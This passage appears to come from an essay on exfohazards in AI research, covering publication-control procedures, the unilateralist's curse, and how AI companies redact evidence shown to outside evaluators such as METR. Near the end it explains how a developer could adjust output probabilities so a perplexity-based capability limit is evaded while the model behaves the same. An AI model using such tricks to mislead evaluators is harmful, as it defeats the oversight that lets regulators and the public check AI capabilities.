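The test therefore suggests that two people can apply the scoring system in roughly the same way. It does not show whether two committees would agree about a dangerous result, how long they would take, or whether their members would leak the result. Navaie also expects a laboratory that adopted the code on its own to take on burdens its competitors avoided, and so wants conferences, funders and regulators to require the code.

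### One result under three procedures

Suppose a researcher builds a tool that detects when a language model is concealing information. While studying why the detector works, she finds that many of the network's attention heads duplicate each other. A small model trained without the duplicates needs 30% less computation. She wants other developers to use the detector but doesn't want to help them train stronger models.

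If she follows Hobbhahn and Chan, she sends the full result to a few trusted colleagues and asks whether the saving is likely to hold at larger scales. If they think it might, she publishes the detector and leaves the explanation in the private document. The process could take a week. But readers may reasonably ask why the detector works, and she has to decide for herself how much to say.

At Conjecture, she would have taken the discovery to her project leader or to Leahy before discussing it with other colleagues. They would probably have moved the work on duplicate heads into a secret project with its own list of members. She would have needed everyone on her original project and most of the trusted outsiders to agree before she could publish the detector. She couldn't have told anyone outside the company that it was interested in duplicate heads.

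Under Navaie's code, she would need a hostile test or an independent replication to support her claim that the detector catches deception. The committee might let her publish the detector with the explanation redacted (L1) and give two outside teams the full analysis to check (L2). The log would record that she had withheld an analysis of the network's architecture and that the committee would reconsider in a year.

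A competent engineer who read that log entry would learn that a safety group had found something about architecture worth hiding. Under Conjecture's rules, much vaguer hints counted as leaks. A more general entry would reveal less but make the decision harder to challenge. How general it should be depends partly on how close others are to the same discovery, which neither the researcher nor a committee is likely to know.

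### When anyone can release a result

These procedures work only if everyone who has the result follows them. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, show what can happen otherwise, even if everybody means well. Suppose that $N$ researchers have a result that would do more harm than good, and that each has an independent probability $p$ of wrongly judging it safe. If any of them can publish alone, the chance that at least one does is

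$$P = 1 - (1-p)^N.$$

If 10 researchers each have an independent 10% chance of wrongly deciding to publish a risky result, the chance that at least one does so is $1 - 0.9^{10}$, or 65%. With 20 researchers it is 88%. The most optimistic researcher decides for the whole group, even though nobody in the example is especially careless.

Bostrom and colleagues give the hydrogen bomb as a real example. Until the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew how it worked, and each had kept the secret. Then staff at *The Progressive*, an American magazine, worked out the mechanism and published it because they believed nuclear secrecy was harming democracy. Bostrom and colleagues thought it was perhaps too soon to say whether this was a mistake. Their clearer example is Thomas Austin, who released a dozen or two European rabbits in Australia in 1859, as many others could have done. The rabbits'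 descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

The calculation assumes that people make mistakes independently. Alignment researchers often read the same forums and learn from the same mentors, so they may make the same mistakes. If the 10 researchers formed two groups whose members always agreed, the chance of release would be $1 - 0.9^2$, or 19%.

The table below uses the same model to compare ways of deciding. Each of 10 researchers has a 10% chance of misjudging a result, whether the result is harmful or safe to publish.

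| Rule for publishing | A harmful result gets out | A safe result stays secret |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone may publish | 65% | Almost never |
| One appointed person decides | 10% | 10% |
| At least six of the ten must approve | 0.01% | 0.2% |
| All ten must approve | Almost never | 65% |

Requiring everyone's approval reverses the unilateralist's curse, so too little is shared instead of too much. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of the United Nations Security Council, where any of five countries can veto a resolution. Conjecture's rule for making a project public had the same weakness, since one overcautious member could block it. Requiring unanimity may be right if a leak would do far more harm than withholding a useful result, but a group should expect to hide a lot of harmless work.

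Majority voting looks excellent here mainly because the model assumes independent errors. If all ten researchers made the same mistakes, a vote would be no better than one person's opinion. A vote also requires sharing the information with ten people, which may be the act in dispute, as Bostrom and colleagues recognized.

A researcher can also correct for the curse without talking to anyone, by asking what she would believe if she knew she was the most optimistic of the people who could publish. In one version of their model, the true values of results and the errors in people's estimates both vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1. If only one researcher could publish, she should do so whenever her estimate is above 0. If two could, each should require an estimate of at least 0.54, and if four could, at least 1. In practice, she has to guess how many others have the result, and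 real estimates are never this tidy, but she should still require a higher estimate when more people could publish.

Scientists have sometimes agreed on common rules. In 1974, American microbiologists paused research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. The pause held until a conference at Asilomar the following year, where scientists agreed on safety guidelines. Researchers cannot discuss an exfohazard as openly as the microbiologists discussed the dangers of their work, because doing so would release it.

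It is also unclear who should have a vote. Bostrom and colleagues note that including only people who can carry out a plan may skew the result, because others may have chosen not to gain that ability. For example, an alignment researcher who refuses to work at an AI developer for fear of speeding up AI might never see the developer's results, so she couldn't vote against sharing them. People affected by a decision also have a claim to take part, but for an exfohazard that could mean everyone.

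The model also assumes that everyone wants what is best for the world. Casper thought that people who work on risky results should have no stake in the profits. Conjecture's policy did not meet this standard, because its coordinator was the chief executive of a company with investors.

Bostrom and colleagues admit that their advice to conform may not have served humanity well in the past. For example, Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going, although most colleagues with access to them probably opposed a leak. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a forum essay, cites this admission as evidence against their advice. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that people may remember the successes of mavericks better than the failures, and that earlier scholars were too deferential for other reasons, so the curse may have provided a useful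 counterweight.

*Rational Unilateralists Aren’t So Cursed* makes the narrower objection that people often talk as if the curse affected everyone, however they reason. Someone who allows for the curse can avoid most of the harm, as the higher thresholds show. Alignment researchers may also have other biases. Newcomers like those Nanda described are already too cautious, while an established researcher whose career depends on publications has a stronger reason to be too optimistic.

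### Respecting the judgement of whoever told you

In 2023, Thane Ruthenis proposed a rule for deciding whether to pass on an idea you heard from someone else. Suppose a colleague tells you an idea and says it may be an exfohazard, but you think it is obvious, irrelevant or nonsense. Ruthenis argued that you shouldn't write a post explaining why, because alignment researchers disagree so deeply about AI that the correct view, whichever it is, looks wrong to nearly all of them. If people repeat whatever they consider harmless, anyone who discovers something dangerous would be wise to tell nobody.

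The rule has an exception for anything you already knew or later discover for yourself. Without it, a stranger could stop you from ever mentioning birds again by telling you they are an exfohazard. With the exception, telling you an idea shouldn't make you more likely to spread it, so colleagues can confide in you fairly safely. They still run some risk, because you might use the idea in your own research. It might also lead you into work where you rediscover it and wrongly conclude that you would have found it anyway.

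One reader suggested adding a time limit to Ruthenis's rule. If you would not have known $X$ before time $t$ without hearing it from someone who considers it exfohazardous, you must not tell anyone $X$ before $t$. For example, if you would have had the idea a week later without your colleague, you only have to keep quiet for a week. This is fairer to the listener but relies on them to estimate $t$, and someone eager to publish will probably choose an early date.

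Another reader objected that the rule would let the most fearful people decide what could be shared, since some think nearly everything is exfohazardous. If Alice tells you about her research and Bob considers it dangerous, the reader asked, why should Bob be able to silence you? Ruthenis replied that only the judgement of the person who told you matters, so Alice can give you permission whatever Bob thinks. The reader accepted the rule on that reading.

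A weaker form of the objection remains. If Alice tells Bob something and Bob tells you, you have to respect Bob's fears about sharing it even if Alice has none. You could ask Alice directly, but that might require revealing what Bob told you. A very fearful person could also restrict many people by telling them ideas, although the time limit makes this less effective for ideas those people would soon have had anyway.

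The reader who raised Bob's case thought the rule was just good manners about secrets. Ruthenis thought secrets said to endanger the world were different. People usually accept that a personal secret belongs to the person who confided it, but a listener who is told that a secret is dangerous to the world may feel entitled to check that claim and ignore it if it seems wrong.

The rule removes much of the unilateralist's curse when one person makes a discovery and tells nine others. If only the discoverer can release it, the chance of a mistaken release falls from 65% to 10%. The rule doesn't help when ten people make the same discovery separately, because each of them qualifies for the exception as a discoverer. It would have left the staff of *The Progressive* free to publish the hydrogen bomb's mechanism, because they worked it out on their own.

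### Trusted networks and payment for silence

Rules like Ruthenis's depend on people keeping their word. Lucius Bushnaq told Hobbhahn and Chan that organisations had almost no way to share sensitive alignment work securely. He suggested nondisclosure agreements and vetting, or at least honour-based agreements that aren't legally binding. He wanted researchers to set these up early, because doing so after a dangerous insight had appeared might waste valuable time.

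One person who replied imagined a version of LessWrong where authors choose who can read each post. Readers might sign a promise not to use the work for capabilities without the author's permission. The same person couldn't quite picture this working, and also suggested small workshops where the organisers choose whom to invite. When Nanda objected that small circles attract few new researchers, the reply was that exciting papers also attract people who want to build better architectures.

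For now, such networks rely mainly on reputation. Conjecture reasoned that anyone who leaked an agreed secret would be distrusted forever, and that this was enough to deter leaks because the alignment field was small. The deterrent weakens as the field grows, since a leaker can more easily find colleagues who haven't heard about the leak. Reputation also does little to restrain someone leaving for a well-paid job at an AI developer.

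Researchers who keep a result secret usually get no credit for it. The forum user niplav and a coauthor outlined a scheme to pay them. The researcher writes a description of the dangerous idea and computes its cryptographic hash, a short code that anyone can calculate from the text but nobody can feasibly turn back into the text. She sends only the hash to an organisation. If somebody else later publishes the idea, she reveals her description. The organisation checks that the description matches the hash, which proves that she had the idea earlier, and pays her for keeping it secret.

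The payment depends on the danger $d$, the time $t$ that she kept quiet, the number of people $n$ who found the idea, and the probability $p$ that someone else would have discovered it. The formula appears to be

$$f = \frac{d\,t}{n} + p\sqrt{d}.$$

However, people might look for dangerous ideas in order to be paid. To discourage this, niplav also gives a version that replaces the last term with a penalty, $-(1-p)\sqrt{d}$, which is largest for ideas nobody else would have found. But the reward grows in proportion to the danger and the penalty only with its square root, so the scheme would still pay well for finding the worst ideas. If an idea has a danger score of 100 and one person hides it for two years, the basic payment is 200, while the penalty is only 10 even if nobody else would ever have found it.

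The two authors offered the equations as rough pointers after a few hours' thought. They named the scheme "Bad IDEA" because they expected it to do more harm than good in biosecurity, but they thought its advantages would probably outweigh its harms in AI capabilities research. Someone would also have to judge how dangerous each idea was, the same problem Navaie's committees face.

### Can several people keep a secret?

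*My Mental Model of Infohazards*, a forum post influenced by Jessica Taylor's writing, rejects sharing within small groups altogether. It starts from the saying that two people can keep a secret if one of them is dead, and from the claim that nothing can be very dangerous if literally everyone knows how it works. It infers that a secret is stable only if nobody, one person, or everyone knows it, and argues that any group that keeps a secret in the meantime is merely trying to gain power from a head start. The post concludes that if you know a supposed infohazard and strongly suspect that someone else does too, you have a duty to make it public after warning your government.

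The suspicion about power is reasonable, but the claim that universal knowledge makes things safe is hard to believe. Cities would not be safer if everyone knew how to make a nuclear weapon from household materials, as in Yudkowsky's example.

A secret also doesn't need to last forever to be useful. Suppose five people know one, and each has a 5% chance of leaking it in any year. The chance that nobody leaks it is $0.95^{10}$, or about 60%, over two years and $0.95^{50}$, or about 8%, over ten. Two years could be enough to develop a defence or finish a piece of alignment research. The post's author distinguishes a permanent secret from one that lasts a long time, and guesses that other people care more about this distinction.

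To improve the argument, one reader distinguished information that reliably causes a catastrophe from information whose dangers people can reduce. The reader thought that humanity would already be doomed if the first kind existed, and that one person can't tell which kind they have found. The reader therefore favored responsible disclosure, in which the discoverer privately warns those who can prepare before telling the public, but accepted that the authorities might not share the discoverer's values. However, nobody can patch a much cheaper way to train AI, and the organisations best able to understand the warning may be the most eager to use the method.

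## What do AI companies withhold, and can outsiders check the reason?

AI developers produce many of the results that could be dangerous to publish, and they have the most to gain from keeping them private. When they withhold something, they often say both that publication could make AI more dangerous and that it would help competitors. Outsiders usually see neither the result nor the discussion behind the decision. In the autumn of 2026, however, an independent group examined confidential evidence at Anthropic, published its conclusions, and disclosed that the company had removed most of the best evidence.

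### What the companies say about publishing

OpenAI's 2018 charter said that the company published most of its research but expected to publish less over time because of safety and security concerns. It also expected sharing research on safety, policy and standards to become more important. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) left out the model's size, architecture, hardware and training method, citing both competition and safety. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told The Verge that competition was the more important reason at the time, though he expected that to change. OpenAI also planned to show further details to outsiders who could advise it on how to weigh competition and safety against the scientific value of openness.

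Anthropic gave a reason closer to the idea of an exfohazard. In *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023), it said that it generally doesn't publish research meant to improve AI's general performance, because it doesn't want to speed up capabilities. This policy allows safety research, and Anthropic has published a lot of it, including the paper on induction heads. That paper still helped other people design an architecture, so the purpose of research doesn't reliably predict its effects.

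The best public evidence about what Google DeepMind withholds comes from its staff. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* interviewed seven current and former researchers and reported that the company had made publication harder. "Strategic" papers on generative AI had to wait six months, and authors often had to persuade several colleagues that a paper was worth releasing. Former researchers said the company was most reluctant to share ideas that competitors could use, or results that made its Gemini models look worse than others. A person close to the company replied that it still published hundreds of papers a year, and that the changes kept researchers from working on papers it would never approve.

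A fixed delay in publishing protects a company's product better than it protects the public. A six-month delay sets competitors back six months, which may be all the company wanted. But a dangerous training method is usually still dangerous six months later, unless somebody has used the time to prepare for it.

### What METR saw at Anthropic

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, it investigated how much Anthropic's AI was speeding up the company's research. Such a speedup matters because it could leave less time to make better AI systems safe.

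Anthropic gave METR access to benchmark scores for unreleased models, data on computing power and training efficiency, staff numbers, internal surveys, and documents about research that AI had done on its own. METR also held about 15 interviews with key employees, on topics agreed in advance that excluded the most sensitive ones. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes METR's account of this access in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves itself). In a few cases, Anthropic withheld relevant information that it considered too sensitive even for METR.

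METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) appeared on 5 November. Its main conclusion was that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 times or 3 times. It thought AI's help with research probably explained most of the speed-up.

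Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, the company's score had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

Other evidence was weaker. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) mentions informal polls on the company's messaging system, in which employees estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. METR gave these answers very little weight, because people put little effort into them and speeding up employees doesn't speed up the whole company to the same degree. The index has problems too. It covers tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate real improvement, and progress in the earlier period may have been unusually slow.

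METR saw no major obstacle to further progress over the next 12 months, whether in algorithms, computing power or data. It was not confident about this, because its view had changed several times as Anthropic gave it more detail. Someone with only the public evidence should therefore be even less confident.

METR's figure was much higher than the acceleration of 1.7 in an earlier Anthropic document because it included newer models that the company hadn't launched. Mowshowitz points out that someone who looked only at public models could still argue that, apart from one sudden jump, the pace hadn't changed. A company that keeps its best models private therefore hides how fast it is progressing, whether or not it means to.

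### What Anthropic removed

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Under their agreement, Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the published version, and METR could disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether its findings depended on what was removed. METR disclosed both. Anthropic had let it state its broadest conclusions about risk freely but had removed more than half of the evidence that METR found most informative.

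Anthropic described these redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." The published report includes a table of important evidence that METR could and couldn't discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic also removed the analysis of possible obstacles to faster progress, so readers can't examine the reasoning behind one of the most alarming conclusions.

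Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the decision on the day the report came out. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that explaining exactly what drove the speed-up would reveal commercially sensitive information. McCandlish added that it might also give others "a roadmap" for going faster, which would worsen the risks METR was worried about.

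The argument for treating a safety technique as an exfohazard also applies to evidence about danger. The evidence that would best convince the public that AI research is accelerating may also show other companies how to accelerate it. For example, if METR's strongest evidence were a chart of how much each use of AI had improved Anthropic's training, a regulator could use it to judge whether the acceleration was real, but a competitor could use it to decide which uses to copy first.

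Anthropic did let METR publish the overall result, which is also useful to competitors. If AI has helped one company roughly double its pace, others have a reason to spend more on the same thing, even if they aren't told how. But OpenAI had already said that AI was speeding up its own research, so the general idea was public. The remaining danger was mostly in the report's details, and Anthropic's choice of which details to remove is consistent with its explanation.

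### How earlier reviews handled private evidence

METR had reviewed Anthropic's documents several times before, and the handling of private evidence varied a good deal.

In October 2025, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) assessed Anthropic's claim that its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models posed a very low, but not negligible, risk of sabotage. Anthropic had written the report and redacted parts of it for publication. METR compared the full and redacted versions and judged that the redactions were justified on balance. Readers still couldn't see the missing passages, but a group with no stake in Anthropic's products had read each one. In March 2026, METR (2026) followed much the same procedure for a report on Claude Opus 4.6 and summarized the redactions in its review.

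The next review, in May 2026, covered an Anthropic report on the risks of automating AI research. The report had no specific redactions for METR to assess. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* explains that the report instead relied heavily on evidence that Anthropic left out, including internal tests of research ability, monitoring for signs of acceleration, and a staff survey that the report only summarized. METR had seen some of this evidence through other projects, but it didn't review whether Anthropic was right to omit it.

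| METR's review | What METR could read | What it could tell readers about the missing evidence |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | The report with and without redactions | The redactions were justified on balance |
| March 2026 | The unredacted report and other materials | A summary of the redactions |
| May 2026 | The report and some of the private evidence behind it | No judgement on whether Anthropic should have left it out |
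| November 2026 | Extensive internal data and about 15 interviews | Anthropic removed most of the key evidence, with descriptions where possible |

A blacked-out passage shows that something is missing. If a company summarizes its evidence in a sentence and keeps the rest in its own files, no visible gap prompts outsiders to ask for a reason. In May, METR (2026) judged that Anthropic's report didn't adequately support its conclusion, partly because the staff survey provided little evidence about the overall risk. METR criticized the survey's sample size and wording, among other things. Outsiders with only the summary would have had more trouble finding those faults.

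By November METR had seen far more but could publish a smaller part of what had persuaded it. That isn't necessarily worse, because METR was now studying how Anthropic improves its models, which is much closer to a trade secret than an argument about whether a finished model would sabotage its users. But readers had to trust METR about most of the case in November, and only about some missing passages in the 2025 review.

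### Two motives for the same redaction

Publishing a training secret that competitors could use to improve their training would speed up AI development and reduce Anthropic's lead. A company would therefore redact it whether it cared only about public safety or only about profit, so an observer can learn almost nothing about the motive from the redaction. For example, an observer who initially thinks the two motives equally likely, and expects either kind of company to redact with a probability of 90%, should still think them equally likely after seeing the redaction.

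Anthropic said in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that it couldn't publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it would be useful to malicious people and some, such as information about compute and training, was commercially sensitive. The description that METR published three weeks later mentioned only the acceleration of other developers, but McCandlish also gave the commercial reason.

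The motives can be told apart only where they would lead to different decisions, as in these simplified cases:

| Information | If the company fears only faster AI | If the company wants only to protect its business |
|---|---|---|
| A cheaper way to train models | Withhold | Withhold |
| Evidence of danger that reveals no method | Publish | Withhold if it could worry customers or investors |
| A safety technique that makes a product more attractive but no more capable | Publish | Withhold |
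| A demonstration that could start a race | Withhold | Publish if it attracts customers |

Anthropic's early chatbot belongs in the last row because, according to Dario Amodei, the company gave up the chance to launch first. DeepMind's reported reluctance to publish unflattering comparisons with other models belongs in the second row. It suggests self-interest rather than concern for safety, since engineers elsewhere could learn little about training from hearing that Gemini did badly on a test.

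Anthropic's August 2026 risk report is a less clear example. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the public version said AI was making the company's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2." The private version, which METR read, gave a central estimate just below 2. It said this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that a factor above 2 seemed plausible. METR used figures from the private version to calculate that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

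Learning that the figure was 1.97 wouldn't help a competitor train a better model, so fear of helping other developers can't explain the wording. The company may have been cautious for commercial reasons, since it was preparing to sell shares to the public, or a writer may have reasonably rounded a doubtful estimate down. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's view that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring."

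Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from that review too, but it let METR publish its criticism, including an embarrassing fact that contained no recipe. This counts in Anthropic's favour because, according to the second row of the table, a company mainly worried about acceleration would do the same.

It is harder to explain why a company that fears faster AI should keep methods of speeding it up for its own use. Anthropic was still using whatever it redacted. One possible reason is that a careful developer needs a lead so that it can slow down as AI nears a dangerous level without a less careful developer overtaking it. This reasoning depends on Anthropic being more careful than its competitors and actually giving up its lead when the time comes. Outsiders couldn't settle either point by reading the redacted pages. In September Amodei called for companies to slow down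 together, which would reduce the need for such a lead, but a common limit would also keep the leading company ahead.

### What a reviewer with access can settle

METR could determine whether the missing evidence existed and whether it supported the published conclusions. It could also compare a private document with a public one, which is how it found the difference in the August report. A reviewer can also recognize some unjustified redactions. If a redaction covered a safety team's complaint or a failed test, and no technical detail, METR could see that the company's explanation was false. Under the terms it described, it could then at least disclose that its findings depended on something Anthropic had removed.

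Judging how much the evidence would help others is harder. Publishing a technique could save OpenAI and Google months, but it does little harm if they already know it. METR is better placed than most to guess whether they do, because Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave it access to their most capable internal models and to private information about the pace of progress for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. But those companies decided which private information METR could disclose, so METR might not be able to say publicly that one company's secret was already known at another.

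Even if people knew all the technical effects of publishing something, they could still disagree about whether to publish it because their values differ. Suppose publishing a redacted chapter would bring dangerous AI two weeks closer but also persuade a government to require stronger safeguards. One person might accept the two weeks in exchange for the safeguards, and another might not. A reviewer can estimate how much sooner dangerous AI would arrive, and perhaps the chance that the government acts, but has no special authority to decide whether the tradeoff is acceptable.

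Reviewers also can't assess material that companies withhold from them. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, a Reuters story, describes a newer arrangement, separate from the November assessment. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space, and access roughly equal to that of Anthropic's risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged documents, or model architecture. Withholding the architecture makes commercial sense, but the induction-heads research had its clearest effect on capabilities in that area, and METR can't check whether the secrecy is reasonable.

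The arrangement improves on some of the earlier terms. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings about risks and incidents. It can demand only narrowly defined redactions, which METR may question publicly without revealing the redacted material. Evaluators with less access have fewer rights, and those on the lowest of three planned levels, where the biosecurity group SecureBio started, need Anthropic's approval to publish. Reuters had reported earlier in the week of the announcement that both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. A person familiar with the talks said that Anthropic had since become more open.

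The companies choose their own reviewers, and experts told Reuters that this raised doubts about independence. METR takes donations and refuses payment for its evaluations, but it acknowledges that AI companies have given it model access and free usage, which it relies on for its research. A company that disliked a review could offer less access next time. METR's criticism of the August report suggests that this hasn't made it timid, but even mild pressure can affect which disputes a small organisation thinks are worth having.

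Every reviewer is also a possible source of leaks. In a security update, METR (2026) described two incidents from earlier that year. In March, attackers stole a key that let them use public AI models at METR's expense. In May, they probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection METR had left exposed by mistake. METR believes they got no sensitive information either time and called the incidents near-misses. Anthropic's fear of leaks is therefore realistic, although its own staff and computers are possible sources too.

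### Parliament asks for the missing pages

On 27 November 2026 Liam Byrne, chair of the House of Commons committee responsible for business and technology, asked Anthropic about the basis for the redactions and requested the full report. Pip White (2026), Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December. White called the missing information "highly commercially sensitive" and said it could accelerate other developers. White accepted that the redactions made METR's work hard to verify, described this as a trade-off the company was still assessing, and said Anthropic broadly agreed with METR's conclusions.

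Byrne (2026) answered the same day. He accepted that there was a case for not publishing the material but asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. He also thought the company's reasoning added to concerns that AI developers put competition ahead of public safety.

Anthropic's letter had treated publication and confidential disclosure together, but his request separates them. If the danger is that other developers will learn the methods, giving a few MPs a confidential copy is much less dangerous than publishing. Anthropic could still argue that politicians and their staff are not used to protecting technical secrets, and that it had shown the material to METR only because METR needed it. But that is an argument about security, and a secure reading room or a visit by a few technical advisers could address it. Protecting the public doesn't obviously require keeping the evidence from everyone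 who might regulate the company.

MPs would still struggle to judge the reason for the redactions. They could ask experts whether the evidence supported METR, but few people outside the largest developers know what would be new to those developers. The government's AI Security Institute has relevant expertise and already works with Anthropic, but only because Anthropic agrees to it. Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill* describes the committee's proposal for a separate regulator that could require independent verification of safety claims. The committee had heard that outside evaluators have no guaranteed access. Mowshowitz, writing about the United States, backed a suggestion that Congress subpoena the full report.

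If a regulator had a legal right to see the evidence, a company could no longer choose who assesses its reason for withholding research. The regulator would still have to work out how much a competitor could learn, and would have to keep the evidence secret too. If officials could read everything but publish nothing, the public would still be relying on someone else's opinion, though voters could hold the people who appointed those officials responsible.

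### OpenAI dismisses three safety researchers

Outside review also depends on employees being willing to talk to reviewers. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust" (*OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, Associated Press, 2026). OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out."

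The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. He said that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Both accounts could be partly true. An employee whose job is to talk to an outside evaluator can still send it something the rules don't allow, and a company can enforce a real rule more strictly against people who have annoyed it. An outsider trying to decide between the accounts would want to know what information the three had shared, whether they had permission, and how OpenAI had treated similar cases. OpenAI presumably considers the shared information sensitive. It can't fully prove its case in public without releasing the material it says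 it was protecting, and former employees can't easily release it either.

Conjecture had promised immediate dismissal for deliberate leaks, and an organisation with real exfohazards needs some penalty of that kind. But if staff don't know which conversations with an evaluator are safe, the cautious ones will say less, and the evaluator won't know what it has missed. A few days after the dismissals, METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, publish assessments promptly, and disclose redactions and limits on access. Private interviews would help only if employees knew what they could say. Former employees had told MPs on Byrne's committee that contracts and financial penalties can discourage people from raising concerns.

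### Publishing figures to agree on limits

Companies sometimes have a safety reason to reveal more about their models. If several developers want to limit how powerful their systems become, each needs to know that the others are keeping to the limit. On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed such limits, as The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). Developers would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, suggested measuring progress by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text.

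On 4 December, Anthropic refused to send Byrne the full METR report. The same day, Jared Kaplan, another Anthropic founder, published the company's own figures on this measure in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) and offered to collaborate.

Perplexity, which is lower for models that predict better, comes from the probabilities that a model gives to the words that really come next. If it gave the $i$-th token in a text a probability of $p_i$, its perplexity over $n$ tokens is

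$$\text{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln p_i\right).$$

A competitor who sees the number learns how far ahead the other company is, but not the model's design, its training data or the techniques its developers used.

A well-informed competitor can still work out a little more. Kaplan led OpenAI's 2020 paper on scaling laws, which found that the logarithm of perplexity falls roughly in proportion to $C^{-0.05}$, where $C$ is the computing power used in training. Suppose that a competitor's model has a perplexity of 6.0 and that Anthropic reports 5.5 on the same text. To match that with its existing methods, the competitor would need more computing power by a factor of about

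$$\left(\frac{\ln 6.0}{\ln 5.5}\right)^{1/0.05} \approx 2.7.$$

If the competitor thinks Anthropic used only 1.5 times as much, it can infer that better methods or data account for the remaining factor of 1.8, and that there are improvements worth looking for. Figures from several years would also show how quickly Anthropic was finding such improvements. These inferences are rough, and they work only if the companies test their models on the same text and allow for differences in how they divide it into tokens.

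A competitor could learn much more from METR's full report, which drew on Anthropic's records of training efficiency and its analysis of possible obstacles. It was therefore consistent for the company to publish a measure of where it stood while withholding evidence of how it was speeding up. Perplexity is also easier to check than a claim about acceleration, because an evaluator who can see a model's probabilities can measure it on private text without learning how the model was trained.

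Kaplan published the figures but doubted that perplexity would work well as a limit. One objection was that it misses much of what makes models capable. After a model has learned to predict text, developers use reinforcement learning to improve its coding or planning, and these gains need not improve its predictions. Because companies could make their systems more powerful this way without changing the official number, a limit on perplexity would push them towards more reinforcement learning, which was another of Kaplan's objections.

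He also thought the measure was easy to game. A developer subject to a limit would want its model to look worse at prediction than it is. Suppose a model always gives the correct next word a probability of 80%, so its perplexity is 1.25. If the developer adjusted the output to give the correct word only 50%, perplexity would rise to 2. As long as the correct word still ranked first every time, the model would choose the same words as before. The change might fool an evaluator who saw only the adjusted probabilities, but one with access to the original model could probably undo it.
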